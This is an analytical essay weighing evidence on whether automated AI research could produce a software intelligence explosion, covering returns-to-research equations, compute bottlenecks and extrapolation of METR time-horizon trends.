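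Bostrom argues in more detail, writing the rate of improvement as the design effort that goes into the system divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each unit of improvement. An explosion needs effort to stay high and recalcitrance to stay low. Thorstad examines five reasons Bostrom gives for low recalcitrance and finds three of them plausible but modest: engineers could tidy up the first brain emulation, train an AI on more material, or run it on more hardware. He says the other two only restate the hope that recalcitrance will be low. They are that one clever insight might be enough, and that an AI might improve abruptly once it relied on its own general reasoning.

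To get hyperbolic growth, Bostrom also has to assume that recalcitrance falls as the system improves. He supposes that capacity has been doubling every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, and says this is in line with Moore's law and advances in software. But the effort behind Moore's law grew greatly. Thorstad's best point against Bostrom is that the history Bostrom cites shows recalcitrance rising.

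### When growth speeds up

Diminishing returns don't rule out an intelligence explosion, because a self-improving system gains researchers as it improves. The outcome depends on whether this workforce grows fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of the problems, and economists have a standard equation for comparing the two.

Let A be the level of AI software, such that doubling A lets the same computers do twice as much research. Let L be the amount of research labour. Then

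growth rate of A = c × Lᵃ × A⁻ᵇ

where c is a constant. The exponent b represents ideas getting harder to find: the larger it is, the more each advance slows down the next. The exponent a represents how much extra researchers help. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if they duplicate each other's work a is lower.

If AI does all the research and compute (the stock of computing power) stays fixed, better software is the only source of extra labour, so L rises in proportion to A. Replacing L with A makes the growth rate proportional to Aᵃ⁻ᵇ. Growth then speeds up as the software improves if a is larger than b, and slows down if a is smaller. The ratio r = a/b is called the returns to research, and the dividing line is r = 1. Roughly, r is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles.

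If b is 1, for example, and the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Three doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 31.5 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 36 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 45 months | 30 years |

The three cases eventually end up very far apart, but after three doublings the first two differ by less than five months, which would be hard to detect in noisy data. So Yudkowsky was right that r = 1 separates two kinds of future, but if r were slightly above or below 1, progress would look gradual for years.

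In the top row, the doubling times shrink steadily and add up to a finite total, so the equation has A reaching infinity after about 93 months, which no real process does. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord concludes that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. One reason is the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop. If AI developers always need at least a few weeks to train and test a new model, growth can't become infinite, however large each improvement is. But Ord also describes a neglected class of growth rates that are faster than exponential and never reach infinity, so an explosion is still possible even if Bostrom's curve is ruled out.

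Automation can also produce a burst of progress when r is below one. Suppose r is 0.7 and software has been doubling once a year. Then AI takes over the research, and the larger workforce makes progress ten times faster overnight. The next doubling takes about five weeks. Each one after that takes 23 per cent longer than the last, but there are still more than five in the first year. The pace returns to one doubling a year after nearly four years and eleven doublings. By the usual definition this isn't an intelligence explosion, because progress slows from the first day, though the difference might not matter to people living through it.

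The equation also changes what Moore's law, Thorstad's example, implies. A 33-million-fold increase in fifty years is about 25 doublings, or between 21 and 22 over the 43 years in which research productivity fell eighteenfold. To keep up that pace, research effort had to rise eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of transistors, so r was about 5. The example shows that research productivity can fall steeply for decades while r remains far above the level an explosion would need. It doesn't show that r is 5 for AI software. Chipmakers also needed ever more expensive factories, and twice the transistors doesn't mean twice the researchers. But evidence that ideas are getting harder to find shows only that b is above zero, and the sceptic's argument requires b to be above a.

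### Estimates for AI software

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improves with how fast the effort behind it grows, and both are hard to measure. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in the field, estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. An earlier Epoch study had estimated nine months for image recognition. Halving every eight months means that efficiency doubles one and a half times a year. If research effort doubled every year over the same period, r would be 1.5, and if it tripled, r would be a little under 1. Even if effort were known to have doubled yearly, the interval of 5 to 14 months would leave r anywhere from about 0.9 to 2.4.

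Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho tried to estimate r in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024). Their central estimates were roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, 1.4 for image recognition and well above 1.4 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The answer therefore depends on which kind of software most resembles frontier AI, and several of the estimates were uncertain enough that the true value could lie on either side of the dividing line.

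Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used evidence like this to answer the diminishing-returns objection in a 2025 Forethought paper, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They accept that ideas get harder to find, but argue that once AI does all the research, each improvement in software also enlarges the workforce. The available estimates, they argue, make it quite plausible that this growth in the workforce outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Their answer works against Thorstad's fishing argument because he gives many examples of falling research productivity but never compares the fall with the growth in labour that automation would bring.

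This answer is less convincing to anyone who doubts the estimates. The historical figures come from a period when companies were adding computing power as well as people, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger experiments. With compute fixed, r could be lower. The estimates are also biased in the other direction, because simply counting copies misses that better software can make the automated researchers cleverer as well as more numerous.

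In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden guess that there is about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year. In a forum post of the same name about the paper, Davidson gives about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress in the same time. A burst with r below one, like the one in the example with r = 0.7, could also be large enough to count, so the 60 per cent isn't the probability that r is above one.

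Tadepalli, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), made the most recent estimate, in October 2026, and objects that all these calculations add up research labour as if enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. That would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does with a given amount of compute on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. AI that becomes only more efficient eventually has to wait for people to finish the tasks it can't do, while AI that becomes more capable but no more efficient has to spread the same compute over more tasks. An explosion therefore needs returns above one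 on both efficiency and capability.

Tadepalli puts the returns to capability at 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and the returns to efficiency at 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. When he draws values at random from each input's range, an explosion occurs in 49 per cent of cases. The model covers only the compute that runs automated researchers, not the compute needed for training and experiments, so other shortages could still prevent an explosion that the model allows.

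In the same model, Thorstad's bottleneck argument depends heavily on the assumption that no research task can make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks and has unlimited compute, while people concentrate on the last tenth. Under that assumption, research goes at most ten times faster, which is Thorstad's figure. Tadepalli lets tasks make up for one another to a limited extent, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. The bottleneck remains, but his formula then gives a ceiling of more than 350 times.

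### Naam, Garicano and Imas

A month earlier, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam was much more sceptical, writing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". If a strength of one is just enough for the loop to sustain itself, its current strength is roughly 0.1 to 0.2, well below Tadepalli's whole interval for either kind of return. Naam still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and says that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

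Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, condenses Naam's case into four arguments. The first is that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of the research process. The second is that each gain in capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last. The third is that faster progress would take exponentially more compute and money, and the fourth is that there was no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

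The second and third of these are about diminishing returns, which aren't enough by themselves, because Moore's law also needed exponentially more resources and its r was about 5. The other two describe the loop as it is now, when people still do part of the work, and this may explain much of the gap between Naam's figure and Tadepalli's. If, for example, doubling the efficiency of AI software currently raises total research output by only 15 per cent, the loop is about a fifth as strong as it would be if output doubled too. A loop that is five times too weak today could therefore be strong enough after full automation. Naam does ask whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would run away, but measuring the current loop can't answer that without some account of how the loop changes as AI takes over more tasks. Advocates have to show that the loop will strengthen, and can't simply assume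 that full automation is coming.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, published in October, Naam (2026) extended his doubts to swarms of AI agents working in parallel. These doubts concern the value of *a* in the growth equation. If the research workforce grew a thousandfold, progress would be about 32 times faster with *a* at 0.5, but only four times faster with *a* at 0.2. Adding copies of an AI is the easiest way for an AI company to expand its research workforce, so a low value of *a* would seriously weaken the advocates' case.

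The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas published *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* in November. Smith reports that they compare AI progress with research spending and find that progress has sped up, but each unit of it has cost more. They also estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

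An intelligence explosion is less likely if ideas get harder to find than if they stay equally easy to find. But Eth, Davidson and Tadepalli also assume that ideas get harder to find, so the disagreement must be over how quickly. Spending is also an awkward measure of research effort, because so much of it goes on computing power. A rising price per unit of progress could mean that good ideas are running out, or that companies are choosing to train larger models. Garicano and Imas also saw an acceleration, while Naam saw none.

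### The replies and their data

The day after Naam's first post, Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported a warning from the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* makes a similar case to policymakers. It notes that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, and it cites preliminary evidence that the feedback loop of AI improving AI could overcome diminishing returns. That cautious wording is fair, but Tadepalli, at the same organisation, found that efficiency progress could narrowly go either way.

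The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers the fishing argument more directly. In a passage that Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI is especially good at picking "low-hanging fruit" through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. If so, AI may find plenty of easy discoveries that people have missed, and Thorstad was too quick to treat difficulty as a feature of the problem alone. But those discoveries will run out too, so Patel's point supports a large burst of progress better than it supports a value of r that stays above one.

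The two sides mostly use different data. Naam relies on figures from OpenAI. Smith offers METR's November assessment of Anthropic as the main evidence on the other side. That assessment uses the company's own capability index and records that outsiders can't see. Garicano and Imas use spending data, and Tadepalli uses published efficiency estimates and METR's time horizons.

Naam also discusses time horizons, which he derives from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. An advocate can object that charts of these measures are poorly suited to showing whether AI research yields less and less. If task length grows by a fixed factor with each extra point on an index, then a straight line on the index means exponential growth in task length. And neither quantity is the A of the growth equation, so a chart of either one can look flat or steep whatever the value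 of r. The objection is sound, but it also applies to advocates who treat a steep chart of time horizons as evidence of an explosion.

The most useful unknown to settle is how fast AI software becomes more efficient, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all his other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth of his simulations where efficiency improved fastest, and in none of the fifth where it improved slowest.

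## Whether computing power and experiments set the pace

The growth equation in the last section has only one input, research labour. AI research also needs compute, because researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it. Sceptics argue that the need for compute would hold back an explosion driven by software alone. Suppose a company's workforce grows from a thousand people to a million automated researchers while its stock of chips stays the same. The new researchers could propose far more experiments than the chips could run, so most experiments would have to wait.

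An advocate could reply that a company which used its chips perfectly would still move very fast. Tom Davidson sets out the sceptic's answer, which he goes on to dispute, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The sceptic argues that ideas get harder to find, so each further advance takes more experiments, and progress slows once the company has got all it can out of a fixed stock of chips.

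### How far labour can replace compute

Economists have a standard formula for how well one input can make up for a shortage of another. Applied to AI research, it is

output = (s × Kᵖ + (1 − s) × Lᵖ)^(1/p)

Output is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, all measured as multiples of today's level. The share s measures how much compute matters at the start, when 1 per cent more compute raises output by s per cent. p represents how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually quote this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p).

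If p is above zero, the elasticity is above one and the inputs are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If p is negative, they are complements and output has a ceiling. With K held at 1, that ceiling is s^(1/p), because Lᵖ approaches zero as L grows without limit. With s at 0.5, the ceiling is 2 if p is −1, but 32 if p is −0.2. The table shows the pace of progress, as a multiple of today's, for increasingly large workforces using the same chips.

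| p | Elasticity | 1,000 times the labour | A million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

Davidson reports that estimates of p for ordinary industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, so the ceiling could be anywhere from about 2 to 100. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research.

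Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett conceded as much in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They used the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which is about 0.7 and makes p roughly −0.4. They wrote that complementarity this strong would end a software-driven explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold.

Davidson wasn't sure how they got that result, but the growth equation gives one way to reach it. With p at −0.4, research effort can never exceed 5.7 times today's. If progress is proportional to effort and b, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find, is 1, then progress is back to today's pace by the time software is 5.7 times as efficient, and it keeps slowing after that. With p at −0.2, the same happens by the time software is 32 times as efficient. So a limit on the speed of research also limits how much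 software can improve during the burst. The arithmetic is correct, but it relies on a value of p that describes factories.

### Two opposite estimates

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

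Their method assumes that a company buys the cheapest mix of researchers and compute that does the job. Compute became far cheaper relative to salaries over the decade. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using much more compute per employee, whereas the mix should have changed much less if they are complements.

The first version of the model has two inputs, employees and compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, so when salaries double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate the two inputs are strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

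In the second version, researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, so as its models grow, a company can run fewer experiments on the same chips. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than salaries, even though compute was getting cheaper. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, so they probably can't do without it. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

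The same purchases therefore look like substitution if they are counted as compute, and like dependence if they are counted as frontier-sized experiments. The choice affects how plausible an explosion is. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity of substitution is above one, an explosion requires only that r, the returns to research, exceed one. If the elasticity is below one, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which they think is fairly implausible.

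Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments stayed constant, and they admit that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result.

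The first estimate has better data behind it, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the answer completely, which shouldn't have happened if that version of the model were right. Companies also bought compute because larger models worked better, which has little to do with replacing researchers. And when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, which is generous, since this one fell from above one to below it. The difference might not matter much in practice, because with s at 0.5, an elasticity of 0.89 puts the ceiling at more than 300 times today's pace.

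### Davidson's replies

Davidson first replies that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands or more. This is a good reason to distrust applying those estimates to AI research, but it doesn't show whether the true value for AI is higher or lower.

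He also points out that these estimates are based on the number of workers and leave out how clever or fast they are. The estimates of r have the same weakness. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if the gain is anywhere near that size, the estimates omit a large effect.

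Estimates over longer periods also tend to show weaker bottlenecks. The economist Charles Jones suggests this may be because businesses need time to reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson thinks automated researchers could reorganise in days or weeks. That may be right, but they might need experiments to find out which new ways of working were effective. He also mentions an extreme case in which AIs do a neural network's arithmetic by reasoning through it, so that labour replaces compute entirely. He accepts that this isn't feasible, and the example is also odd because the AIs would themselves be running on chips.

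His argument about efficiency is better. Researchers need compute only to run experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the input that was assumed to be fixed grows.

A sceptic can answer, as in the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, that only experiments near the frontier count. Better algorithms don't make more of these possible, because the frontier moves too. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller experiments. He also notes that over the past ten years training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell, yet software progress did not slow down.

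That second reply is the most persuasive part of his note, because the evidence comes from AI research itself. But it assumes that software progress has been steady. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill call the evidence for a constant rate quite weak, and think that reasoning models may have sped it up. The number of researchers also rose over the same years, which could have hidden a growing shortage of experiments.

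There is also some evidence against relying on small experiments. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson reports his University of Chicago team's finding that the algorithmic improvements that add most to capability at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If that is right, researchers confined to small experiments would mostly find small improvements. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the 2024 study that estimated r for several kinds of software, had already raised a similar worry. It noted that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas.

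Finally, Davidson considers the ceiling itself by imagining a company that receives trillions of superintelligent researchers today but no new chips. He finds it implausible that its progress would speed up less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that it would speed up less than thirtyfold. The researchers could improve every part of the software, design better experiments and stop the failing ones early, whereas the owner of a washing-machine factory has far fewer such options. They could also try several routes to better AI, and only one would need to work with little compute. He concludes that p is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

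The argument has no data to support it at this point. Davidson formed his view of the maximum speed by thinking it through and talking to AI researchers, then worked backwards from it to p. He acknowledges that a sceptic could maintain that the maximum speed is low.

He adds that within his range the value of p makes little difference early on. That is true when labour has grown tenfold, but when it has grown a thousandfold, the table shows a pace of 10 at one end of his range and 32 at the other. He concludes that there is a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) at least 100,000-fold in under a year. He also says that his earlier report with Eth probably set p a little too high by assuming it was zero, and that he finds it hard to tell whether he and Epoch disagree about the conclusion.

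### Compute's share of research

Setting p at zero removes the ceiling but leaves the bottleneck. The formula becomes output = Kˢ × L¹⁻ˢ, and the result depends heavily on s. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a formula of this type for technology in general. It gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for around 70 per cent of spending on research and development, but AI companies divide their spending very differently.

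Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for 59 to 75 per cent of research spending at a leading AI company, and take two-thirds as their central figure. They compare OpenAI's growth in staff and compute since late 2022 with estimates of how fast training became more efficient. This comparison implies that r is a little below one when labour and compute grow together. If compute stays fixed, only labour's third of the input can grow, so the effective return is a third as large, or roughly 0.3. Their higher estimates, based on counts of published papers, also fall below one after the same adjustment.

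Davidson had written that if p is zero, returns to software research look "comfortably good enough" for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill also assume p is zero but reach the opposite answer, so measuring p would not settle the disagreement. The share, s, also changes the ceilings in the table. When p is −0.2, raising s from a half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to less than 8.

The adjustment isn't decisive either. A company's spending shows how much each input matters only if markets are competitive, and Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips. Ho and Whitfill also note that AI companies borrow ideas from academic researchers, whose numbers and compute have probably grown more slowly. Counting them would lower the measured growth in inputs and so raise the estimate of r.

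All these calculations hold compute fixed, which no AI company intends to do. Epoch AI thought growth would likely accelerate if companies automated research and also kept adding compute, though it found no strong evidence that software alone would be enough. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes two further feedback loops. In one, AI designs better chips; in the other, AI and robots build more of them. Advocates can still argue for an explosion based on these loops if software progress stalls. But new chips have to be manufactured, so this explosion would be slower than one that needs only new code, and other people would have more time to notice and respond.

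### Swarms of agents

A million researchers might have to wait for things other than chips. Ho and Whitfill argue that infinitely many Alec Radfords could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that somebody has to divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results, and that today's tools limit how much research effort a project can absorb. Those tools are improving, with Anthropic's teams of AI agents as one example. Historically they have improved quickly enough that a shortage of research effort was usually a bigger problem than the limit on absorbing it, but automation could change that.

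Naam makes the strongest version of this argument in his essay on swarms, where he distinguishes speed from intelligence. Agents working in parallel get through many problems faster, he writes, but in experiments their gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He thinks studies that predict an explosion assume far larger gains than anyone has observed.

He also cites figures from inside OpenAI, where the number of tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) used per researcher grew by a factor of 124, but the number of experiments per researcher grew by a factor of only 1.6. That is about 7 per cent more experiments for each doubling of tokens. A shortage of chips would produce this pattern, but so would agents that spent most of their tokens checking code, or researchers who ran larger experiments or chose them more carefully. Davidson's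 case depends partly on better-chosen experiments, which a count of experiments can't measure.

Naam says that he is describing copies of today's models and that the data are sparse. The preface to his essay notes that many people attribute OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, to a large swarm. If they are right, parallel agents can contribute to very hard problems, which counts against Naam's doubts about swarms. But it does little to answer the objection about compute, because mathematicians can check a proof without training a large model.

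John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described another bottleneck in a discussion published by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. He said research still gets stuck wherever the models are weakest, such as in judgement or in checking their own work. A model that writes far more code than a person therefore doesn't make a researcher a hundred times more productive. Better models could remove this bottleneck without any additional chips.

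Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, summed up the contrary view in the same discussion. If labour can replace compute easily enough, running hundreds of thousands of copies of an agent even slightly better than every human at AI research will overcome every other bottleneck, as many people imagine. But if p is −0.4, a million times the labour gives less than six times the speed.

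### An experiment that would help

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data and should run experiments instead. They suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to teams of researchers and measuring how much each team improves AI software. For example, every team could try to cut the compute needed to train a language model to a set standard, with some teams receiving ten or a hundred times as much compute as others. The historical data is confounded because the companies with the most chips also tend to hire the best people, and random assignment would deal with this problem.

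To estimate p, the organisers would also have to vary labour, perhaps by giving some teams many more AI agents. p would be negative if ten times the labour multiplied progress by more in the compute-rich teams than in the compute-poor ones, and positive if the reverse were true. In a second test, they would try the improvements that teams found with small budgets in much larger training runs, to see whether the gains carried over.

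Ho and Whitfill point out that few organisations could run such a trial at frontier scale, because testing an idea at that scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run. A commenter on their post thought it would be more useful to study the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as how much data models need in order to learn. Such a study would help show whether automated researchers are coming, but not how much they could do with a fixed stock of chips.

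Nobody appears to have published the results of a trial like this. Whitfill and Wu said in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure the elasticity, and fourteen months later Tadepalli still left the role of experimental compute to future research. The AI companies are best placed to run such a trial, but they have commercial reasons to keep the results private. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful in assessing its research.

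## Whether trends can be extended to a date

The estimates of returns and bottlenecks concern how fast AI could improve once it does its own research, but they don't give a date for when that will begin. Advocates usually estimate the date by extending a steady growth trend until it reaches a level at which AI could take over the research. The trend they use most is METR's time horizon.

### How METR measures a time horizon

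A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can run unattended. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. Such a curve has the form

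chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

A model's time horizon is an average over tasks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

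METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer, because someone who already knew the project would be faster. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one.

### Extending the line

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) gives METR's latest figures, with time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months and public models reaching up to 27 hours. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 74 times as long, or 6.2 doublings away. At 3.6 months each, those doublings would take about 22 months, until the autumn of 2028. At seven months each, METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, they would take about 43 months, until the middle of 2030.

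The table shows how many months it takes to get from 27 hours to each of three targets. In the last two columns, the first doubling takes 3.6 months. Each later doubling is 10 per cent shorter than the one before in one column, and 10 per cent longer in the other.

| Target | Doublings | 3.6 months each | 7 months each | Getting shorter | Getting longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 | 18 | 9 | 10 |
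| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 | 43 | 17 | 29 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 34 | 67 | 23 | 53 |

A gradual bend in the curve hardly changes the projected date for the nearest target, but the dates for the furthest target range from less than two years away to more than five.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, had already reported that pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. METR's November figures did not yet show that slowdown.

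### Objections to the measurement

For most of this period, METR had few long tasks on which to test models. Its *February 2026 progress report* acknowledges that the tasks behind the original trend mostly took people eight hours or less. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, of which only 31 took eight hours or more. As a result, METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, about 12 hours, had a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It has since added much longer tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, and the 27-hour figure comes from the new set.

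Errors in measuring how long the tasks take humans have a fairly small effect on a projected date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. One possible bias remains untested. If more skilled people were timed on the harder tasks, those tasks look shorter than they are, and the true growth has been faster.

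The statistician William Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that, for AI, tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard as tasks that take them thirty. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the older part of the trend a poor guide. It doesn't account for the recent part, because Fithian finds that above half an hour difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, and OpenAI's o3 had already reached an hour and a half by the spring of 2025.

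Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like a thermometer's, so nobody can say whether AI is "improving exponentially". He is probably right about capability in general, but a forecaster who wants a date needs only a stable trend and a target on the same scale. The objection is therefore strongest where the target is uncertain.

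Critics also dislike the 50 per cent success threshold. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin complains that people who cite the graph consistently choose the 50 per cent version over the more modest 80 per cent one. A reader commenting on *Misplaced panic over AI progress* explains that a 50 per cent success rate is transformative in research, where someone checks the output and keeps only what works, but a disaster in a product that goes straight to customers.

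The fitted curve gives a rough idea of how much requiring more reliability would delay a milestone. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Together with the 50 per cent figure, this makes β about 0.8 and implies a 99 per cent horizon of only half a minute. That estimate is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because they would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort them. If horizons at every level of reliability double at the same pace, as the 50 and 80 per cent ones roughly have, requiring 80 per cent reliability instead of 50 delays any milestone by about nine months at the current pace, and requiring 99 per cent delays it by nearly two and a half years. On that assumption, the objection makes the forecast date later but doesn't refute the argument.

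The objection about messy work is harder to answer this way. METR itself finds that AI agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated METR horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation puts the 80 per cent horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. He says this is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work, which would make that estimate about 12 minutes.

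Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's own figure of 27 hours is for 50 per cent success, so the 80 per cent figure must be lower. If it is lower by the same factor as for GPT-5, the gap shrinks to about 25-fold, which is still very large. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, real work will fall further behind the benchmark rather than staying a year or two behind, and the date on the chart won't apply to it.

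### The AI 2027 model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. An accompanying computer model forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The scenario wasn't any author's median forecast, but the authors argued that 2027 was plausible and used the model to support this.

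The simpler of the model's two methods extended METR's trend. It started from an 80 per cent time horizon of 15 minutes that was doubling every 4.5 months, and calculated when the horizon would reach the level of a superhuman coder. Lifland thought that level was a horizon of ten years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought it was a month and a half. The first estimate is 80 times the second, a difference of 6.3 doublings, which is slightly more than the gap between 27 hours and a work-year.

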